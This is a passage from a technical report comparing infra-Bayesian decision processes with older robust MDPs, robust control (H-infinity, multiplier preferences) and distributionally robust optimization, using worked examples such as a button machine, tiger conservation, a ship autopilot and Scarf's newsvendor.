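| What nature may choose | Best guarantee | A policy that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each button works, separately | 0 | Any |
| The probability that the left button is the working one, with a new draw at each visit | 2.37 | Toss a coin at every visit |
| Which button works, once and for all | 4.29 | Toss a coin at the first visit, then keep to the working button |

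Under the history-dependent policy in the last row, what the agent does at later visits depends on what happened at the first. This policy beats every stationary policy because the set isn't convex. Once nature can also choose a probability of 1/2, the agent can't learn anything about the next visit from past results, and the guarantee falls to 2.37.

This is consistent with the earlier observation that a set of distributions and its closed convex hull have the same worst cases. That observation concerns mixing distributions over whole histories, which amounts to tossing a coin once to decide permanently which button works. Mixing transition models amounts to tossing the coin again at each visit.

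With convex rectangular sets, the agent thus has nothing useful to learn about nature's choices. An infra-Bayesian agent that uses such sets as hypotheses can still learn, but only by shifting weight between hypotheses.

### What goes wrong without rectangularity

For general sets of models, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Wiesemann and colleagues proved this even for convex sets. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, that uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits each of n towns exactly once.

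In this proof, a traveller moves at random along one-way roads and earns 1 whenever they are at home, including at the start. The traveller makes no decisions. Nature chooses each road's probability so that the probabilities of the roads into each town add up to 1, as do those of the roads out of it. This constraint links nature's choices in different towns, so the set isn't rectangular. It also implies that the expected time until the traveller returns home is at most n steps. The worst-case total is therefore at least 1/(1 − γ^n), and nature can reach this bound only if the traveller always returns after exactly n steps. That is possible exactly when a round trip through all the towns exists, so a fast way to compute the worst case would also be a fast way to decide whether there is such a trip.

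Without rectangularity, the best policy may also depend on where the agent starts. Suppose nature chooses a single number that affects two states, and a high number is bad in one while a low number is bad in the other. Nature can't choose the worst number for both states, which helps an agent that might start in either but not one that knows its starting state. Grand-Clément gives an example in which no policy is optimal in both situations.

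Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) prove in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for a compact convex set, the state-by-state recursion gives the correct worst case for every stationary policy, reward function, discount and starting distribution only if the set is rectangular by state. Grand-Clément's 2026 notes include a similar theorem for policies that are optimal from every starting distribution. If these policies must also be deterministic, the convex hull of the set must be rectangular by state and action.

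Some other sets work when rewards do not depend on the next state, as in Gelb's definition. For example, every transition distribution might be a known mixture of a few unknown ones, so that an agent learning about one state would also learn about others. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a policy's worst case over such a set is the same as over its *rectangular extension*, the smallest set that contains it and is rectangular by state and action. The links between states therefore don't affect the worst case, and Grand-Clément and colleagues remark that non-rectangularity appears useless in these models. This is a good argument for rectangular sets where speed matters, but it doesn't make them accurate descriptions of a world with fixed but unknown laws.

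*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that, even with rectangular transitions, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard if the costs are also unknown and nature picks them from a finite, non-rectangular list. This result does not apply to Gelb's infra-MDPs, because the agent knows the rewards.

Other researchers accept non-rectangular sets and let the agent use its memory. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lets the agent use the whole history, while nature must keep to one model. The agent's objective is its long-run average reward, which a finite period of experimentation does not lower. On the button machine, for example, the agent could press the wrong button once without lowering its average.

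### Gelb's process beside the theorems of 2005

A *crisp infra-MDP* assigns a credal set C(s, a) to every state and action. The hypothesis is true if the next state always follows some distribution in C(s, a). Gelb calls a strategy for nature a *copolicy*. Nature chooses a distribution from C(s, a) after seeing the state and action, and its choice may depend on the whole history.

This definition lets nature choose independently for each state-action pair, so the process is rectangular by state and action. The two inequalities above show that the optimal value is the same whether or not nature can use the history. Grand-Clément describes a nature with exactly the powers of a copolicy and proves that, against a stationary policy, it can do no more harm than one that uses a single model throughout. The table compares the conditions in Grand-Clément's version of the 2005 theorems with those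 of a proposition that Gelb credits to Appel and Kosoy.

| | Robust MDP, rectangular by state and action | Crisp infra-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | Finite | Finite |
| Sets of distributions | Compact | Closed and convex |
| Rewards | May depend on the next state | Depend on the state and action |
| Nature | Keeps to one model or reacts to the history | Reacts to the history |
| Competing policies | May use the history and randomise | May use the history |
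| Conclusion | A stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every start | A stationary policy is optimal |

With finitely many states, every closed set of distributions is compact, so the conditions on the right imply those on the left. The difference in rewards is superficial, because a state can include a record of the last transition. Appel and Kosoy's proposition is therefore a special case of the older theorem.

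Their proof instead starts with an optimal policy and, at some step, switches to whichever policy is best for the state reached by then. The switch cannot lower the worst-case value, and repeating it produces a stationary policy. This works only if one can compute the worst case in two stages, first after each possible history and then across histories. Gelb states this for crisp infra-Bayesian hypotheses in general, but it fails for COPY and REVERSE HEADS, where the two-stage calculation halves the best plan's guarantee. The calculation is valid in an infra-MDP because nature chooses afresh after every history.

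For a finite number of steps, both theories compute an optimal policy by *backward induction*. The recursion for robust MDPs starts from the last step and works back with

v_n(s) = max over a of min over p in C(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ · E_p[v_(n+1)(s′)]]

Gelb's recursion leaves out r(s, a) at every step before the last, so as written it optimises only the final reward. In the tiger example, a group following it would manage in every year but the last, however much managing cost in those years. With the yearly cost of 0.2 included, the group should also do nothing in the second-to-last year. Restoring the missing term gives the older algorithm. Both are fast if it is easy to minimise an expectation over each credal set, as when the set has few corners.

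### The game and its older relatives

Lloyd Shapley introduced *stochastic games* in 1953, in which two players repeatedly choose actions that together determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Satia and Lave noticed the resemblance to robust MDPs. In Shapley's games the players move simultaneously, which corresponds to sets that are rectangular by state. Sets that are rectangular by state and action correspond to games of *perfect information*, in which nature sees the agent's action before moving.

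The correspondence also explains why rectangular sets are easy to handle. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are distributions and whose rewards are the agent's losses. Nature can solve this MDP one state at a time only if its choices in different states are independent, as they are when the set is rectangular.

Gelb likewise describes an infra-MDP as a zero-sum game between the agent and Murphy. If a credal set has finitely many corners, Murphy can always do his worst by choosing one of them, so in the tiger example he chooses between risks of 0.08 and 0.2. Gelb calls this a *single-controller* game because Murphy's choice alone fixes the distribution of the next state. The name is slightly misleading, since the agent's action determines Murphy's options. If the group manages the tigers, Murphy has only one option, a risk of 0.05. A theorem about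 games in which one player has no influence on the transitions therefore may not apply. Gelb makes the comparison to borrow results about learning in games.

The tiger example is also a *bounded-parameter MDP*, a class that Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean introduced in 1997, in which each transition probability lies in a known interval. Their methods find both the worst-case and best-case values of a policy, which for doing nothing would be −6.43 and −4.19, while an infra-Bayesian agent uses only the worst-case value.

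### Merging states

Gelb also uses infra-MDPs to simplify a large MDP. Suppose a detailed model distinguishes tigers in well-connected habitats, whose yearly risk without management is 0.08, from tigers in poorly connected ones, whose risk is 0.2. Merging the two states into "extant" gives a risk interval from 0.08 to 0.2, and the group no longer has to model how the habitats change. In general, the credal set for a merged state and an action is the closed convex hull of the original states' next-state distributions under that action, with the next states merged in the same way.

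The agent can guarantee in the large MDP anything it can guarantee in the small infra-MDP. Suppose the agent observes only merged states. Given its observations so far, each of the original states has some probability, so the next merged state follows a weighted average of the original distributions. The convex hull contains all such averages. The weights can change with the history, so nature's choice must be allowed to depend on the history. Gelb's construction covers only the transitions. If states with different rewards are merged, the guarantee still holds as long as the merged state gets the lowest of those rewards.

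The guarantee can be much lower than the best policy for the detailed model would earn. If the habitats are well connected and stay that way, the best policy is to do nothing, which earns −4.19. The group that merged the states manages them instead and gets −4.48.

Merging states in this way also predates infra-Bayesianism. Givan, Leach and Dean proposed bounded-parameter MDPs partly for this purpose. Gelb's convex hulls are more precise than their intervals. If two next states are equally likely from every original state, the convex hull contains only distributions that make them equally likely, whereas separate intervals allow one probability to be high and the other low.

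### Hidden states

The general form of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *causal law*, which assigns a set of distributions over histories to each policy. A *crisp* causal law comes from a set of environments and assigns to each policy the closed convex hull of the distributions over histories that those environments produce with that policy. A crisp infra-MDP determines such a law, with one environment for each copolicy, but not every crisp causal law comes from an infra-MDP.

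The button machine with one permanently working button is an example of a law that does not. It consists of two environments. An infra-MDP with the same visible states would have to let either button fail at any visit, so the agent could guarantee nothing. Under the causal law, an agent that presses the left button first and switches if it fails is sure of at least 3.84. (The 4.29 in the table requires a random first press, and infra-Bayesian policies are deterministic.)

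A *crisp infra-POMDP* can represent this law. In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees an observation that depends on the state but may not reveal it. The infra-Bayesian version has credal sets for the transitions and the initial state. For the machine, the hidden part of the state is which button works. The initial credal set contains every distribution over the two possibilities, and nothing after the start is ambiguous.

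Gelb shows that the same construction works for every crisp causal law. Each hidden state consists of an environment and the history so far. Murphy chooses the environment at the start, and ordinary probabilities determine the rest. Conversely, every crisp infra-POMDP determines a crisp causal law, and converting a law into a process and back returns the original law.

This equivalence shows how general crisp causal laws are, but it does not make them easier to use, because the constructed process usually has infinitely many states, even for an agent with two actions and two observations. Crisp causal laws also include robust MDPs with non-rectangular sets, since the hidden state can record which model nature picked, so the NP-hardness results apply to them too. To plan quickly, an infra-Bayesian agent has to restrict its hypotheses. Infra-MDPs do this by requiring rectangular credal sets,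 a restriction operations researchers had already found.

### Transitions that are not credal sets

Infra-Bayesian processes have no direct counterpart among standard robust MDPs when their transitions are general infradistributions. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines POMDPs whose transitions use *contributions*, measures with a total mass of at most one. The missing mass causes no loss, so in terms of rewards it acts like a chance of the best possible outcome.

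Suppose the conservation group is fully confident that a risk of 0.08 is possible if it does nothing, but gives the risk of 0.2 a confidence of only 0.9. Nature can then choose 0.2 only by accepting a 0.1 chance, each year, that all further losses stop. Because this chance applies every year, a small loss of confidence has a large effect. At a confidence of 0.9, doing nothing is worth −4.60 in the worst case, so managing is still better. If the confidence falls to 0.85, the worst case becomes a risk of 0.08, doing nothing is worth −4.19, and the group stops managing.

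The robust Bellman equation still has a unique solution after this change if no measure has a mass above one, because the new operation multiplies the difference between any two guesses at the solution by at most γ. This argument can fail if a measure has a larger mass. With γ = 0.9, a mass of 1.25 could multiply the difference by 1.125, pushing the two guesses further apart.

Even here, part of the mathematics dates to 1967, when Eric Denardo showed that dynamic programming needs little more than an operation that is monotone and a contraction. Transitions with masses of at most one provide both properties. Infra-Bayesian authors use these transitions in a new way, to describe environments that predict what the agent would do.

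## How does robust control express distrust of a model?

A robust Markov decision process starts with the set of transition probabilities that nature may choose from. Control engineers, and later macroeconomists, started instead with a single model that they did not fully trust, and penalized nature's departures from it.

### Steering against the worst disturbance

*A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008) describes the engineer's problem as finding a controller that performs acceptably for a family of systems and disturbances, instead of one system with known inputs. *H-infinity control* does this by limiting how strongly the controlled system can amplify a disturbance.

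Take a ship's autopilot. Let x be the deviation from the course, u the autopilot's correction and w the push of the sea, so that the next deviation is x + u + w. The autopilot sees x before it chooses u, but it does not see w. Deviations and corrections are both costly, and each step brings a reward of −(x² + u²). For a ship that starts on course, H-infinity control looks for a rule that guarantees

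sum of (x² + u²) ≤ θ · sum of w²

for every sequence of pushes. (Engineers usually state the bound as a gain, which is √θ.)

The same requirement describes a zero-sum game. The autopilot maximizes the total of −(x² + u²) + θw², and nature minimizes it, with a penalty of θ for each unit of w². *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* (1995), by Başar and Bernhard, treats dynamic games as the most natural framework for such designs.

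To solve the game, suppose that the best guaranteed total from a deviation x is −Px². Then

−Px² = max over u of min over w of [−x² − u² + θw² − P(x + u + w)²]

If θ is larger than P, the worst push is w = P(x + u)/(θ − P). Substituting this value of w and maximising over u gives the rule u = −(P − 1)x, where P is the positive solution of P² − P = θ/(θ − 1).

| Penalty θ | Correction | Largest ratio of squared error to squared disturbance | Average reward per step in random seas (variance 1) |
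|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.62 of the deviation | 3.62 | −1.62 |
| 3 | 0.82 of the deviation | 2.48 | −1.73 |
| 2 | The whole deviation | 2 | −2 |

The first row shows the ordinary optimal autopilot, which does best when the pushes are independent and average out to zero. It does worst in a steady current, which holds the ship off course and produces the ratio of 3.62. A robust autopilot corrects harder and gives up some average reward for a better guarantee.

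No guarantee is possible for θ below 2. For such θ, the solution P exceeds θ, so a larger push always lowers the autopilot's payoff by more than it raises nature's penalty, and nature can drive the total to minus infinity whatever the autopilot does. Control theorists call this threshold the *breakdown point*.

David Jacobson connected this game with random disturbances in 1973. In *risk-sensitive control*, the disturbances are normally distributed and the controller maximises

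−θ · log E[exp(−total reward/θ)]

This expression penalizes variable rewards, more heavily when θ is small. If the pushes have variance 1/2, the risk-sensitive autopilot follows exactly the rule in the table for the same θ. For another variance σ², the matching penalty in the game is θ/(2σ²). Below the breakdown point, the expectation of the exponential becomes infinite. So one can describe the same controller as trusting its model but disliking risk, or as planning for the worst pushes from the sea when those pushes carry a penalty.

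### A reference model and a price for leaving it

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent used this equivalence to model households and central banks that doubt their own forecasts. The decision maker has a *reference model* q, a best guess at the true distribution. Nature may replace it by another distribution p, and *relative entropy* measures the distance:

R(p‖q) = E_p[log(p/q)]

It is 0 if p equals q and infinite if p gives positive probability to something that q rules out. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, sets out the two criteria that Hansen and Sargent proposed. *Multiplier preferences* rank an act f by

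V(f) = min over p of [E_p[u(f)] + θ · R(p‖q)]

so they are variational preferences whose index is θ times relative entropy. *Constraint preferences* instead take the lowest expected utility over all p with R(p‖q) ≤ η, which is maxmin expected utility with a particular credal set.

Minimising over p with calculus shows that nature multiplies each state's probability by exp(−u/θ) and rescales, so that bad states become more likely. Putting this p back into the formula gives

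V(f) = −θ · log E_q[exp(−u(f)/θ)]

which is the risk-sensitive criterion again. Suppose the reference model describes a fair coin, a bet yields a utility of 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and θ is 1. The value of the bet is −log((1 + e⁻¹)/2) = 0.380, and nature's distorted probability of heads is e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.269. The other 0.111 is the entropy penalty. For small stakes or a large θ, the value is close to the expected utility minus the variance divided by 2θ, which gives 0.375 here.

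Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, link the two criteria by Lagrange's method. If V(θ) is the best value an agent can reach with penalty θ, and K(η) the best value with entropy limit η, then

V(θ) = min over η ≥ 0 of [K(η) + θη] and K(η) = max over θ ≥ 0 of [V(θ) − θη]

For the coin, θ = 1 corresponds to a limit of η = 0.111. Under this limit, nature again chooses a probability of 0.269, which is now also the value of the bet because no penalty is added.

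The match between θ and η holds for only one act at a time. If the bet pays only 1/2, the agent with θ = 1 values it at 0.219, more than half of 0.380, because nature distorts the model less when less is at stake. A constraint agent whose limit η makes the full bet worth 0.380 values the half-sized bet at exactly 0.190. The two theories therefore give the same best plan in a given problem once θ and η are matched, but they describe different preferences.

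Economists find this approach practical because one model and one number generate the whole set of priors, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory leaves an applied researcher to specify. Hansen and colleagues point out that when shocks follow a Brownian motion (the continuous-time form of normal noise), finite entropy lets nature change the drift of a process but not its volatility. They discount entropy over time so that nature can use models that an endless record of data would rule out but a finite record might not. Otherwise the agent's predictions would eventually merge with the true ones, and its distrust of the model would fade.

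### How large should the penalty be?

The value of θ means little by itself, since doubling all utilities doubles the θ that represents the same preferences. Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent proposed choosing θ based on how easily a statistician could tell the worst-case model from the reference model. Given n observations, the statistician guesses whichever model makes the data more likely. The *detection-error probability* is the chance of a wrong guess if each model is equally likely to have produced the data.

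With θ = 1, nature's distorted model gives the coin a 0.269 chance of heads. After ten tosses, the statistician guesses the distorted model if there are at most three heads. This guess is wrong 17% of the time if the coin is fair, and the statistician misses the distorted model 27% of the time, for an average error rate of 22%. After fifty tosses the average falls to about 4%, so someone whose reference model rests on fifty tosses would be guarding against a model they could nearly always tell apart from it using the data. With θ = 3, nature's probability of heads is 0.417, the average error rate after fifty tosses is about 28%, and the bet is worth 0.459. More data thus justify a larger penalty on nature and less caution. *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems* (Hansen, Mayer and Sargent, 2010) uses the same method when the agent cannot observe the state directly.

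This calibrates the agent's fear to what is statistically plausible, which may differ from how much a person actually fears. Strzalecki shows how to measure a person's actual fear from their choices. The curvature of their utility function follows from the sure amount they consider as good as a bet on an urn with known, equal proportions of two colours. The sure amount they consider as good as the same bet on an urn of unknown composition then determines θ.

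### The axioms behind the entropy formula

Strzalecki proved that the choice of relative entropy over other distances follows from a familiar axiom, Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose preferences satisfy the axioms for variational preferences, including the continuity condition that makes probabilities countably additive, and at least three non-overlapping events matter to the decision maker. Then the preferences are multiplier preferences exactly when they also satisfy the sure-thing principle. The axioms determine q uniquely, and θ as well once the scale of utility is fixed.

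Whether multiplier preferences can produce the popular choices in Ellsberg's experiment depends on what counts as a state. If the states are the three colours, they cannot, because those choices violate the sure-thing principle, which multiplier preferences satisfy. They can if the states are the possible contents of the urn, so that in each state every bet is a lottery with known odds. For example, suppose the reference model gives equal probability to an urn with sixty black balls and an urn with sixty yellow ones. With θ = 1, the bet on red is then worth 0.333 and the bet on black 0.279, while black or yellow is worth 0.667 and red or yellow 0.612. These values match the popular choices because the agent dislikes uncertainty about the urn's contents more than the known risk of the draw.

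Without lotteries, every act yields a definite outcome in each state, and multiplier preferences rank acts as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with probabilities q and utility −exp(−u/θ) would. Strzalecki notes that choices among such acts cannot separate distrust of the model from aversion to risk. His second set of axioms replaces the lotteries with another source of subjective uncertainty, so observers can still distinguish distrust from risk aversion by comparing a person's attitudes to the two sources. Jacobson's controller had the same ambiguity. Because of it, market behaviour alone may not show whether investors fear risk or fear that their models are wrong.

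### The dispute over time consistency

Epstein and Schneider (2003) objected to constraint preferences because the set of distributions within an entropy limit is not rectangular. The problem appears when the bettor in the coin example sees the roll of a ten-sided die before the toss. Under the reference model, the die is fair and independent of the coin. The entropy limit for the die and the coin together is 0.111. Before the roll, the bet on heads is worth 0.269, as it was without the die. But the set includes a distribution that differs from the reference model only in making tails certain after a 7, because its relative entropy, 0.1 · log 2 = 0.069, is within the limit. The set includes a similar distribution for every other number, so if the bettor conditions each distribution in the set on the roll, the bet is worth 0 whatever the die shows.

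Hansen and Sargent avoid this by giving nature a budget of entropy. *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) replies to earlier versions of the criticism. In it, the agent tracks *continuation entropy*, the part of the budget that nature's original worst-case plan left for the rest of the problem. Nature cannot change the probabilities of events that have already happened or can no longer happen. In the example, nature has 0.111 left after every roll, and the bet is still worth 0.269.

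Epstein and Schneider accept that the agent will then carry out its original plan. They object that this holds only for comparisons with that plan, and that later choices can depend on what would have happened in branches that did not occur. Suppose an odd roll now cancels the bet and pays a sure 0.33. Nature gains almost nothing by distorting probabilities after an odd roll, so it saves its budget for even rolls, where it can use twice as much. After an even roll, nature's probability of heads is 0.18 instead of 0.27, although the coin and the bet are the same. In Epstein and Schneider's own example, a consumer changes spending in one event because prices would have been different in another.

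They also reject the defence that economists only need to explain one optimal plan. A Bayesian who believed the worst-case distribution would choose the same plan, so the case for robust preferences has to rest on how people behave across different problems.

Hansen and Sargent reply that other accepted theories also let preferences depend on such variables. In models of habit, for instance, today's preferences depend on past consumption, which depended on what the consumer expected at the time. They concede that one can calculate a habit from past consumption alone, whereas continuation entropy is forward-looking and comes from nature's optimisation. They also argue that the dependence does not rule out dynamic programming.

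Epstein and Schneider's own remedy is to replace the entropy set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. They distinguish the distributions a person considers possible from the set that represents the person's preferences, and say they know of no intuitive behaviour that the larger set rules out. The die example seems to be a counterexample. The rectangular set contains a distribution under which the coin lands tails whatever number is rolled, so the bet is worth nothing even before the roll, merely because the bettor will see an irrelevant number. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, object more generally that the enlargement adds so many models that the resulting decisions are implausibly cautious.

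Epstein and Schneider also suggest a better rectangular set, with a separate entropy limit at each step. With a limit of 0.111 for the toss, the bet is worth 0.269 again. But this set requires choosing a limit for every date and state, and Hansen and Sargent ask why an agent would commit to those limits any more than to continuation entropy.

Multiplier preferences avoid this difficulty. The relative entropy of a two-stage distribution is the relative entropy of the first stage plus the expected relative entropy of the second, so the penalty can be applied one stage at a time. With θ = 1, the bet is worth 0.380 before the roll and after every roll, whatever an odd number would have paid. This fits the earlier result of Gumen and Savochkin that, among variational preferences, only multiplier preferences can stay consistent with earlier plans after updating. Epstein and Schneider's criticism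 of constraint preferences and Hansen and Sargent's criticism of the enlarged set both seem right, and together they favour penalising relative entropy over limiting it.

### When every model on the list is wrong

A single reference model is a poor summary for a government that has a dozen climate models. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, therefore start with a set Q of *structured models*, which have a scientific or other substantive motivation. The decision maker suspects that none of them is exactly right. All other distributions are *unstructured*: they explain nothing and serve only as protection. The criterion is

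V(f) = min over p of [E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q)]

where c(p, q) is a measure of distance. If c is θ times relative entropy, one can compute the multiplier value for each q in Q and take the lowest.

Suppose the structured models give a coin a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and θ is 1. The bet on heads is worth −log(0.6 + 0.4e⁻¹) = 0.291. Someone who was sure that one of the models was right would value it at 0.4, following Wald's rule, which is the limit as θ grows. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call such a person neutral towards misspecification.

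Their axioms use two rankings, like the theory of objective and subjective rationality described earlier. One act is defensibly better than another if its value is at least as high for every structured model, after allowing for errors in that model. A caution axiom then extends this ranking to a complete one. The set Q is part of the description of the problem, so it need not be inferred from choices. The theory cannot stay within maxmin expected utility, because if the defensible ranking satisfied Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence, the decision maker would have to be neutral towards misspecification. The theory therefore has to weaken that axiom to cover only mixtures with the same weight on the sure outcome, which allows caution to depend on the size of the stakes.

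### The entropy penalty as an infradistribution

Because multiplier preferences are variational, they correspond to a C-additive infradistribution when the state space is finite and rewards replace the engineers' costs. The penalty θ · R(p‖q) is the constant paired with p. For the bet on the fair coin, the minimising a-measure gives heads a probability of 0.269 and has a constant of 0.111.

On infinite spaces, relative entropy can violate the compactness condition, but this can't happen if all rewards are between 0 and 1. Penalties above 1 then make no difference, so we can drop every p with θ · R(p‖q) > 1. The remaining distributions form a compact set on the spaces that Appel and Kosoy consider. Bounded rewards also prevent the autopilot's breakdown, which requires losses that can grow without limit.

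The infra-Bayesian update generally depends on what the agent planned to do had the evidence been different. Here that plan doesn't affect how the agent ranks acts, because E_q[exp(−f/θ)] is a sum over states and the part outside the observed event is the same for every act the agent compares. After the update, the agent ranks acts as if it had conditioned q on the evidence and kept the same θ.

The larger difference between the two theories is that robust control needs a reference model. Kosoy's hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 leaves the odd ones unconstrained. A robust controller would need probabilities for the odd bits before it could doubt them. If it took them to be fair and used θ = 1, it would value a bet on the next odd bit at 0.380, where the infra-Bayesian agent assigns 0. Lowering θ towards 0 removes the difference for bets on finitely many bits, because q then matters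 only through what it rules out. But other credal sets, such as the set in which state 2 is at least twice as likely as state 3, have no natural centre to serve as q. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory already did without a centre; as Hansen and colleagues note, no prior in its set has a special status.

A credal set's lower expectation is guaranteed only if the true distribution belongs to the set. In robust control, the guarantee weakens gradually as the true distribution moves away from the structured models. With the criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, which is also an infradistribution when c is relative entropy, the expected utility of an act is at least V(f) − θd if the true distribution has relative entropy d from the nearest structured model. In the last coin example, a true probability of 0.35 lies outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6, but d is only 0.005, so the guarantee falls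 from 0.291 to 0.286. An infra-Bayesian agent could use infradistributions of this kind as hypotheses to allow for the possibility that all its credal sets are slightly wrong.

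## How does distributionally robust optimization choose its set of distributions?

Robust control starts from a reference model and guards against departures from it. Operations researchers first built sets of distributions from a few summary figures, and now mostly build them from data. Their problem, *distributionally robust optimization*, is to find

max over decisions x of min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[f(x, z)]

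where f(x, z) is the reward from decision x when the uncertain quantity takes the value z. The *ambiguity set* 𝒫 contains every distribution the decision maker wants to guard against. The rule is maxmin expected utility, and the field's own contribution is a stock of recipes for 𝒫 and fast ways to compute the worst case.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field in terms of losses, which this report treats as negative rewards. It places the field between two older methods. Stochastic programming, which dates from 1955, uses a single distribution. Robust optimization, which Allen Soyster proposed in 1973, uses only a range of possible values for z. This gives the same answers as using an ambiguity set that contains every distribution on that range.

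### Scarf's newsvendor

Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper is usually considered the first in the field. A newsvendor buys papers for 1 each, sells them for 5, and throws away the rest. Demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the vendor knows nothing else about it. For a price p and a cost c, Scarf's rule is to order

mean + ½ · standard deviation · [√((p − c)/c) − √(c/(p − c))]

which is 115 papers here. In the worst case, demand is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. The vendor then sells 95 papers on average and makes a profit of 360.

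No other distribution in the set is worse. The number of papers sold is the smaller of demand D and 115, which is never less than the quadratic 115 − (140 − D)²/100 and equals it at D = 90 and D = 140. The quadratic's expected value depends only on the mean and variance of demand, and is 115 − (20² + 40²)/100 = 95. Expected sales are therefore at least 95 under every distribution in the set.

Demand that can only be 90 or 140 is unrealistic. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, mention the criticism that such worst cases make the model too conservative, but reply that the order it recommends is what matters in practice. The order in this example, 115 papers, is sensible. If demand were normally distributed, it would earn an expected profit of 371.9, compared with 372.0 for the best order, 117 papers.

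### Sets defined by expectations

Scarf's set is a *moment set*, which contains all distributions that give certain functions g(z) prescribed expectations m. In his case the functions are z and z². The comparison with a quadratic is an instance of a general dual formula:

min over P in 𝒫 of E_P[f(z)] = max of λ₀ + λ·m, subject to λ₀ + λ·g(z) ≤ f(z) for every z

Nature looks for the distribution with the lowest expected reward. The dual problem is to find, among the combinations of the functions g that never exceed the reward, the one with the highest expected value. The dual is Walley's natural extension, with m as the fair prices of the functions g. The two problems have the same value if, for example, f is bounded and m is not on the edge of the set of possible expectations.

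The dual has few unknowns, but one constraint for every value of z. If z takes finitely many values, the dual is a linear programme. If the set fixes means and covariances and the reward is piecewise linear, it becomes a semidefinite programme, a convex problem for which standard solvers exist. In harder cases, an algorithm can solve the problem with a few of the constraints, find the value of z whose constraint the solution violates most, add that constraint and repeat. Kuhn and colleagues report that the number of rounds can in theory grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, but that a few rounds are often enough in practice.

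In practice the mean and covariance are estimates, so in 2010 Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed letting them vary within a region that contains the true values with a chosen level of confidence. But very different distributions can share a mean and covariance, so the set remains large even when both are known exactly.

### Sets around a reference distribution

Other ambiguity sets contain every distribution close to a reference distribution Q. Q is often the *empirical distribution*, which gives every observation the same probability. Suppose the observations are 1, 2 and 3, the reward for an outcome z is −|z|, and z must lie between 0 and 4. The expected reward under Q is then −2. The table shows five such sets, each sized so that its lowest expected reward is −2.5.

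| Set | Size | A worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 0.25 | A quarter of the probability of each observation moves to 4 |
| Total variation | 0.167 | Half the probability of 1 moves to 4 |
| χ² divergence | 0.375 | 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583 |
| Relative entropy | 0.197 | 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616 |
| Wasserstein | 0.5 | The observations become 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 |

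The contamination set comes from Peter Huber's 1964 work on outliers, in which an arbitrary source produces a share ε of the data. The set contains every mixture (1 − ε)Q + εR, where R is any distribution, so the lowest expected reward is (1 − ε) · E_Q[f] + ε · min f. An infra-Bayesian agent gets the same value from a prior that gives weight 1 − ε to Q and weight ε to complete ignorance. A total variation set contains all distributions that differ from Q by at most ε in the probability of any event. The worst-case distribution in this set can take probability from the best outcomes only, so a smaller ε has the same effect in the table.

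A *φ-divergence* measures the distance from Q by

D(P, Q) = E_Q[φ(P(z)/Q(z))]

where φ is a convex function with its minimum, 0, at 1. Taking φ(s) = (s − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, s log s − s + 1 gives relative entropy, and ½|s − 1| gives total variation. For the set of all P within a distance ε > 0 of Q, the lowest expected reward is

max over λ ≥ 0 and τ of [τ − λε − E_Q[λ · φ*((τ − f(z))/λ)]], with φ*(t) = max over s ≥ 0 of [ts − φ(s)]

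Total variation needs an extra condition on τ. With a thousand observations, nature chooses a thousand probabilities, but the dual is easy to solve because it has only two unknowns and is concave in both. For relative entropy, maximising over τ gives Hansen and Sargent's formula from the previous section. No distribution in a χ² or relative entropy set can give positive probability to values that Q rules out, so in the example the lowest expected reward cannot fall below −3, however large the set is.

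The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, if each is a pile of sand and effort is the amount moved times the distance. For a radius ε > 0, the dual is

max over λ ≥ 0 of [E_Q[min over y of (f(y) + λ · |y − z|)] − λε]

so nature considers each observation z separately and pays λ for every unit of distance it moves the observation. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed that this often leads to a finite convex problem, and in many cases to a linear programme. Earlier methods had used global optimization, which quickly became too slow. A typical sufficient condition is that the possible values of z form a convex set and the reward is the smallest of finitely many functions that are convex in z. Choosing the best decision as well requires the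 reward to be concave in x. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) derives a second finite convex problem, whose solution is a worst-case distribution.

### Robustness as regularisation

Suppose now that z in the example can be any real number. The reward −|z| changes by at most 1 when z moves by 1, so an effort of 0.5 can lower the expected reward by at most 0.5. Moving every observation up by 0.5 achieves this, so the worst-case mean reward is −2.5, or a mean loss of 2.5. The dual gives the same answer. At λ = 1, nature gains nothing by moving an observation, and the value is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5. At a lower λ, nature could reduce the value without limit by moving observations towards infinity, and a higher λ only increases the amount subtracted, 0.5λ.

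More generally, Kuhn and colleagues prove that if the reward is concave in z and L is the most it can change per unit of distance, then

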